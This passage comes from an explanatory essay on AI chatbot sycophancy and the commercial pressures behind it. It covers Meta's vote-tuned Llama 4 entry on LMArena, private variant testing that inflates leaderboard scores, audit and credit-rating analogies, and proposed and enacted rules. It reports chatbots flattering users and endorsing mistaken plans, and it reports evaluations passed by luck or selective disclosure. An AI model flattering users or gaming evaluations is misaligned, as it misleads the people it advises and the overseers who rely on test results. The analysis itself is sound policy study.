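The classifier also didn't check whether the chatbot had endorsed a mistaken belief or bad behaviour. So the votes are good evidence that people like warmth, but they don't measure how much people reward agreement.

### Llama 4 and the version built for voters

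In April 2025 Meta submitted a conversation-tuned version of its new Llama 4 Maverick model to the LMArena leaderboard. It ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. People who tried the public version found that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled replies they had seen on the leaderboard.

Meta had disclosed that its entry differed from the public version, calling it an "experimental chat version" that was "optimised for conversationality" (Tech Edition, 2025). But LMArena said Meta should have been clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The site published more than 2,000 of the model's contests and added the public version to the leaderboard. *Meta's Maverick AI Falls Short in LM Arena Benchmark Rankings* reports that the public version ranked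 well behind the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Meta tailored an experimental version of Llama 4 to the voters on Arena's leaderboard, while people who downloaded Llama 4 got a plainer model. The episode shows that a developer will adapt a model to win votes when a high ranking is valuable. It is weaker evidence about sycophancy, because the known differences are in expressiveness and emoji use. Consistent with this, the experimental version fell in the rankings after Arena adjusted for tone and style.

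Singh and colleagues also found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before releasing Llama 4. Publishing only the best result inflates the score. To show how much luck can matter, the researchers entered one model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, a gap well within the margin of error, but four other models ranked between them. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

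The size of this advantage is disputed. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage, but about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena replied that the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differed. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, enough to win 51.6% of contests against an otherwise equal opponent.

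New votes will correct a score that was high by luck, as Arena says, but not one that was high because voters enjoyed being flattered, since new voters will probably enjoy it too. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of another model, which scored 1059 and 1097. If a gap like that comes from real differences in how the versions answer, a company that picks the higher-scoring version gets a model people like more, whether for its accuracy or its flattery.

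### How the leaderboard's rules have changed

By September 2025, LMArena's policy was to list only models that the public could use. Companies could still test several unreleased variants anonymously. If they later released one, its score stayed preliminary until enough people had voted on it after the release. According to Arena, the April 2026 policy lets a company show an unreleased model's score early if it publicly promises to release the model within two weeks.

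These rules make it harder to win a high ranking with one model and release another, so a company that wants the top place must release the model voters like. Under the current rules, Meta would have had to release its emoji-filled version to keep second place. If voters reward flattery, the fairer rules could bring more of it into the products people use.

In 2026 Arena introduced a leaderboard that takes factual accuracy into account as well as votes. This should lower the scores of models that agree with false claims, but checking facts can't determine who was to blame for a quarrel. In July, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the site also began ranking models with reward models built from millions of users' votes. The reward models can score a new model before many people have voted on it, but they may also reproduce any preference voters have for agreement.

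### Linking flattery to the number of users

No study described here compares how much each chatbot flatters with how many people use it or return to it. Researchers would need to test the consumer products regularly with the same questions, including some about personal conflicts, and compare the results with each product's user numbers and retention. An average sycophancy score weighted by each product's number of users would rise if people moved to more flattering chatbots, even if no chatbot changed.

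A simple correlation between flattery and popularity would be hard to interpret, because a popular chatbot may also be cheaper, write better code or come installed on people's phones. Tracking users as a company changes its chatbot would be more informative, but outsiders would usually need the company's cooperation.

Leaderboard votes could provide part of the answer sooner. Arena releases some of its data, and its analysts already adjust for length, formatting and tone. Researchers could also score how far each answer sides with the user's stated view, then estimate how many leaderboard points agreement adds when warmth is held constant. The votes would still measure visitors' reactions to anonymous chatbots, and someone who votes for a flattering answer may not want to use that chatbot every day.

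## Which reforms still work when users can leave?

Users who dislike a reformed chatbot can go back to an older model, change a setting or try another company. Most proposals for reducing flattery allow all of this, so they have to work even on people who would rather avoid them. The exception is preventing people from choosing their own adviser, which economists have tried with pollution auditors in India.

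### Auditors whom factories couldn't choose

In 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat began requiring highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the state regulator. Each factory picked and paid its auditor, as a bond issuer picks and pays its rating agency. An audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could bar auditors who filed false reports.

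These safeguards didn't work well. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory, cost roughly 40,000 to carry out, so many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) left about half of 473 factories under the old audit system and randomly chose the rest for a new one for two years. Under the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and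 the last quarter 35,000.

Repeating even a modest share of readings can catch an auditor who cheats often. If each reading has an independent one-in-five chance of being repeated, and an auditor falsifies ten, the chance that none of the false readings will be repeated is 11% (0.8¹⁰).

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported that a factory met the standard in 29% of cases. The new system cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Factories' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punishes hardest. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more truthfully under the new system than under the old one.

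The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Without repeat checks, a factory could bribe its assigned auditor. If auditors weren't randomly assigned, the checks would be a weak incentive, because an auditor hoping for more work would still profit from a reputation for leniency. If the researchers are right, testing for flattery will achieve less while users can choose the chatbot they like best.

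Roughly 30% of factories failed to submit a report under both systems. But a factory that owed a report and didn't file it risked closure or the loss of its water and electricity, while a user who leaves a frank chatbot faces no penalty.

### A board to assign credit raters

In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment to make a similar change to the rating of structured products (Dyess, 2015, *Credit Rating Agency Review Board*). Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker sponsored it, and its full text is in the SEC's *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2011).

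An issuer would still have paid for a first rating, but it would have had to apply to a new board, with investors' representatives in the majority. The board would have picked a qualified agency, perhaps by lottery or rotation, and could not have considered the issuer's preference. It would have evaluated the agencies every year and given more work to those with better records.

The amendment would also have let issuers buy additional ratings from agencies they chose. Issuers would have had to tell the public whether a rating came from an assigned agency, and it would have been illegal to pass off a later rating as the assigned one.

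That freedom could have weakened the reform. Investors who relied on the assigned rating would have had an unbiased opinion. But in the earlier example of two honest agencies, if regulators accepted the higher of the assigned rating and one bought later, the rating they used would have been 0.56 notches too high on average. The plan would have worked only if investors and regulators gave the assigned rating special weight.

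The amendment never became law because Congressman Barney Frank removed it when House and Senate negotiators merged their bills. He thought it left too many questions about its consequences. The Dodd-Frank Act instead ordered the SEC to study the idea and then to set up an assignment system as it found "necessary or appropriate", in the words of the U.S. Code (2010).

The SEC's staff finished the study in December 2012. They found that random assignment could reduce the conflict of interest but might fail because issuers could keep shopping for extra ratings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* (2024). The SEC's public discussion in May 2013 ended without agreement, and the agency chose not to write the rules.

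The industry had other objections. The American Securitization Forum complained that a government-backed board would replace the agencies' independent judgement, according to the think tank CEPR (2013). Critics also feared that the board might assign a bond to an agency that wasn't qualified to rate it. CEPR (2015), which supported the plan, asked why a bank would sell a bond that a professional at a major agency couldn't understand.

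Martin Hughes, the head of Redwood Trust, which had itself passed over S&P in 2010, suggested a rival rule that no agency should rate two deals in a row from the same issuer. Dyess replies that an agency would then try to please the issuer to win the deal after next. Gujarat's experience supports Dyess, since false reports were common there despite the three-year limit.

### Assigning the testers instead of the chatbots

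Assigning people a chatbot would be impractical. Gujarat could make a factory use a particular auditor because the law required an audit, but no law requires people to ask a chatbot about a quarrel. Someone assigned a blunt chatbot could borrow a friend's or download a model to their own computer. Assignment might also deprive them of a chatbot that was better at writing code, and companies would have less reason to improve their products if they couldn't win customers.

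Having a board assign chatbots to users would be hard to justify even if it were practical. People ask chatbots about politics, religion and illness, and the board would influence what they heard about all of these. Governments can more easily override a customer's choice when other people depend on the result, as investors depend on a rating. The flatmate in the antibiotics example also has an interest in the chatbot's advice, but he has no right to choose which friends the other man consults. Assignment would be more reasonable if both men agreed to let a chatbot settle their quarrel, because then neither should pick the chatbot alone.

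Parts of the Gujarat design could still apply to chatbot testing. A company that picks and pays its outside tester has the same power over the tester as a factory had over its auditor. Companies could instead pay into a common pool, and an independent body could assign the testers at random. The testers would use ordinary consumer accounts without telling the company. A second team would repeat some of the tests, and testers with more accurate results would earn more.

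Such tests needn't be large. Suppose a company reports that when users are in the wrong, its chatbot sides with them 20% of the time. With 1,000 test conversations, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points, so a true rate of 25% would be clearly distinguishable from the reported one.

Flattery is hard to measure because two readers may disagree about who was at fault in a quarrel. If testers earn more for agreeing with a second team, they may learn to guess the popular verdict. A partial solution is to describe each quarrel to the chatbot twice, once from each person's side. A chatbot that tells both people they were entirely right has contradicted itself, whoever was to blame. Conlon and Schwardmann did something similar when they sent their models the same economic decision in messages that leaned opposite ways.

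The design could also protect a user-independent reward that relies on outside raters. A developer that picks those raters can replace the strict ones when its chatbot loses users. Random assignment and repeat checks would make this harder.

Paying the developers themselves for accuracy is less promising. The legal scholar Robert Rhee proposed a similar bonus for accurate credit ratings, funded from the big agencies' revenue. Dyess points out that an agency could ignore the bonus and win more business with generous ratings. A chatbot company could likewise ignore a prize for accuracy and earn more from subscribers who like being flattered.

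### Publishing sycophancy scores

Users often can't tell when a chatbot agrees with them too much, so published sycophancy scores could help those who want frank advice find it. The scores would also give developers a reason to make their chatbots frank, because users could see the difference, unlike readers in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model.

In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that researchers had already published test questions for sycophancy, but that OpenAI hadn't disclosed which tests it used to decide whether a model was ready for release. OpenAI later published sycophancy scores for GPT-5 but gave none for GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2 when it announced GPT-4o's retirement. If companies can choose when to publish, they can hide bad scores, as issuers once hid bad ratings. A useful rule would require a published score for every release, based on tests of the product people use, including the company's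 standing instructions.

Developers could get round published sycophancy scores by training their chatbots on the public test questions, so testers would need to keep some questions secret and replace them regularly. Users who want agreement could get round the scores more easily, by looking up the most sycophantic chatbot and switching to it. Testers can score a downloadable model, but not every altered copy that people make of it.

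Scores help people choose without restricting them, so users' autonomy is hardly an objection. But scores will reduce flattery only to the extent that users prefer frank advice once they can recognise it, and the readers in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model would not prefer it.

### A frank default and a choice of tone

A developer could make frank judgement the default and let users choose how warmly the chatbot expresses it. Users who never change the settings would get frank advice, and those who wanted kindness wouldn't have to switch chatbots to get it. Cheng and colleagues' experiment on tone suggests that a chatbot can be warm without endorsing what the user did.

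OpenAI's experience with GPT-5 suggests that a company can keep a less sycophantic default despite users' protests, although GPT-5's successors may have regained some of GPT-4o's agreeableness. Users can still move to a rival whose default is more flattering. A default interferes less with their autonomy than a fixed personality would, because they can change it. A chatbot has to behave in some way before anyone changes its settings, though some users may still feel that the company is steering them.

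Letting users choose a chatbot's tone is safe only if the choice doesn't change its judgement. A developer or regulator could therefore test the chatbot on the same quarrels in each setting and limit how much its verdicts may differ. If the limit were five quarrels in 100, a chatbot that blamed the user in 70 on its blunt setting would have to blame the user in at least 65 on its gentle one.

Users can get around such a limit by writing their own instructions. Keough's tests of Google's models suggest that instructions can change a model's sycophancy a great deal. A developer could train its chatbot to give the same verdict whatever the instructions, but users who download a model can retrain it as they like.

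The objection from autonomy is serious here. A nervous candidate may want a pep talk before an interview, and a lawyer may want the strongest case for her client. Giving either of them a balanced judgement they didn't ask for would be patronising.

The Franken amendment suggests a compromise. It would have let issuers buy extra ratings but not present them as the assigned one. Similarly, a chatbot could argue the user's side on request, as long as it made clear that this wasn't its own assessment. The man with the antibiotics could still get a defence of what he told his flatmate, and he could ignore the disclaimer. But if people like flattery mainly when they take it for an honest opinion, as Cheng and colleagues suggest, the disclaimer would make it much less appealing.

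### A limit that better retention can't override

A developer can also set a limit on sycophancy in advance and reject every candidate model above it before looking at retention. In the earlier example, where the developer chose each release for retention, the share of mistaken plans that its chatbot endorsed rose from 20% to about 33% over ten releases. With a fixed limit of 20% and accurate measurement, the share could not have risen above 20%.

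The limit has to stay the same from one release to the next. If each release is allowed to be one percentage point worse than the last, the sycophancy rate can climb from 20% to 30% in ten releases.

Developers could also pass the test by luck. Suppose a candidate endorses 22% of mistaken plans, and passes if it endorses at most 200 out of 1,000 in a test. It has about a 7% chance of passing on a single attempt, but about a 50% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts with fresh questions. The same bias arises when an issuer publishes only its best rating. The developer should therefore count failed attempts too.

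OpenAI promised a rule of this kind after withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Georgetown Law asked what score the company would require and who had approved the April release. Those details matter because a rule doesn't constrain a company that can quietly loosen its limit after losing users. Managers at credit rating agencies kept a similar freedom after the American reforms. A developer could make its limit harder to loosen by publishing it and explaining any revision.

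Unlike a rule about settings, a release limit restricts the company rather than its users, who mostly wouldn't notice which candidate models the company had rejected. User autonomy becomes an issue when a company withdraws a model that people already rely on, as the protests over GPT-4o showed. Giving users time to adjust would address part of that complaint.

The main weakness is that only the company that sets a limit risks losing users over it. If many leave, its managers will be under pressure to relax the limit, and those users will find flattery elsewhere. A company can apply its limit to a downloadable model before publishing it, but it can't stop other people from retraining the copies.

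### The same minimum for every provider

A legal minimum standard would spare frank developers this disadvantage because their rivals would have to meet it too. Users could then find flattery by switching providers only if the new provider broke the rules or wasn't covered by them.

Common standards need enforcement, as vehicle testing in New York and the old audits in Gujarat suggest. A minimum standard for chatbots would therefore need testers whom the companies don't choose, and penalties large enough to outweigh the benefit of gaining users through flattery.

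Some users would go to foreign services or downloadable models that the law didn't cover. Suppose that when a user is in the wrong, every regulated chatbot takes the user's side 20% of the time and an unregulated one does so 60% of the time. If a tenth of all conversations moved to the unregulated one, the overall rate would be 24%. Half would have to move to raise it to 40%. A law can therefore reduce flattery overall even if some users leave regulated chatbots, although those users may be the ones flattery harms most.

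Providers, like users, can leave in response to a reform. The Dodd-Frank Act made rating agencies liable for material errors in ratings that appeared in bond prospectuses. According to the Congressional Research Service, the three big agencies responded by opposing the use of their ratings in prospectuses for asset-backed securities, which threatened to shut down that market. The SEC then suspended the new liability for those securities indefinitely, and the suspension was still in force in 2024. A government that tries to regulate chatbot companies may face a similar threat if its citizens rely on their products.

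The strongest objection to a legal minimum is that it would threaten users' autonomy. A regulator that decided how often chatbots must blame their users would be setting official opinions about marriages and friendships. Its decisions could be especially unfair to people whose lives the majority disapproves of, such as some of the LGBTQ+ users who valued a chatbot's support. American rating agencies long escaped liability by arguing that their ratings were opinions protected by the First Amendment, and chatbot companies would probably try the same defence.

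A narrower minimum standard would avoid much of this. It could require a chatbot to give the same factual answers whatever the user hopes to hear, and forbid it from declaring both sides of the same quarrel entirely right. Testers could check both requirements without deciding who was to blame. A chatbot that excused everyone a little would still pass, so meeting the standard would fall well short of giving good advice.

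### What governments have done

On 9 December 2025, attorneys general from 42 American states and territories wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". Attorneys general enforce their states' consumer protection laws. Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025), a law firm's summary, says the letter treats such outputs as "dark patterns", or designs that manipulate users. The attorneys general argue that companies could be liable under existing laws that require them to warn of risks and forbid them to sell defective products.

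In their letter, the state attorneys general ask for policies on sycophancy, safety tests, warnings to users, procedures for recalling harmful models and third-party audits, according to Inside Investigator's *Tong, 41 other AGs turn to AI execs*. They also ask companies to "separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General*. That request comes closest to a release rule that user retention can't override. But a company could still choose a mildly flattering model for its popularity if it didn't regard mild flattery as a safety matter.

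The attorneys general asked the companies to commit to these safeguards by 16 January 2026, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Warning Letter from 42 State Attorneys General to Anthropic, Apple, Chai AI* (2025). The letter has no legal force, although its signatories could sue. Its definition of sycophancy may also be too narrow to cover a reformed chatbot. Fox Rothschild describes sycophantic outputs as those of a model that "single-mindedly pursues human approval". A developer could argue that this description doesn't fit a model trained without rewarding users' approval, even if the developer then picked the version with the best user retention.

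California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet people's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. Companies must tell users they are talking to an AI if users might otherwise think it was a person, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If a company knows a user is a child, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break.

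None of these duties limits flattery. The reminders may shorten children's sessions, but they don't affect how a company chooses the model those children return to. An earlier version of the bill would also have restricted unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage heavier use, but legislators removed that part before passing the bill.

China's rules on human-like AI services have been in force since July 2026. The draft its internet regulator published in December 2025 came closer to regulating retention than California's law does. It barred providers from designing services to make users dependent or to replace their social lives, and it required a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use. It also prohibited emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions, which could cover extreme flattery but probably not a chatbot that regularly takes the user's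 side in small quarrels.

Even if the final rules keep the ban on aiming for user dependence, a company could still aim for return visits. A Chinese developer could defend its retention target as OpenAI does, by treating return visits as a sign of usefulness.
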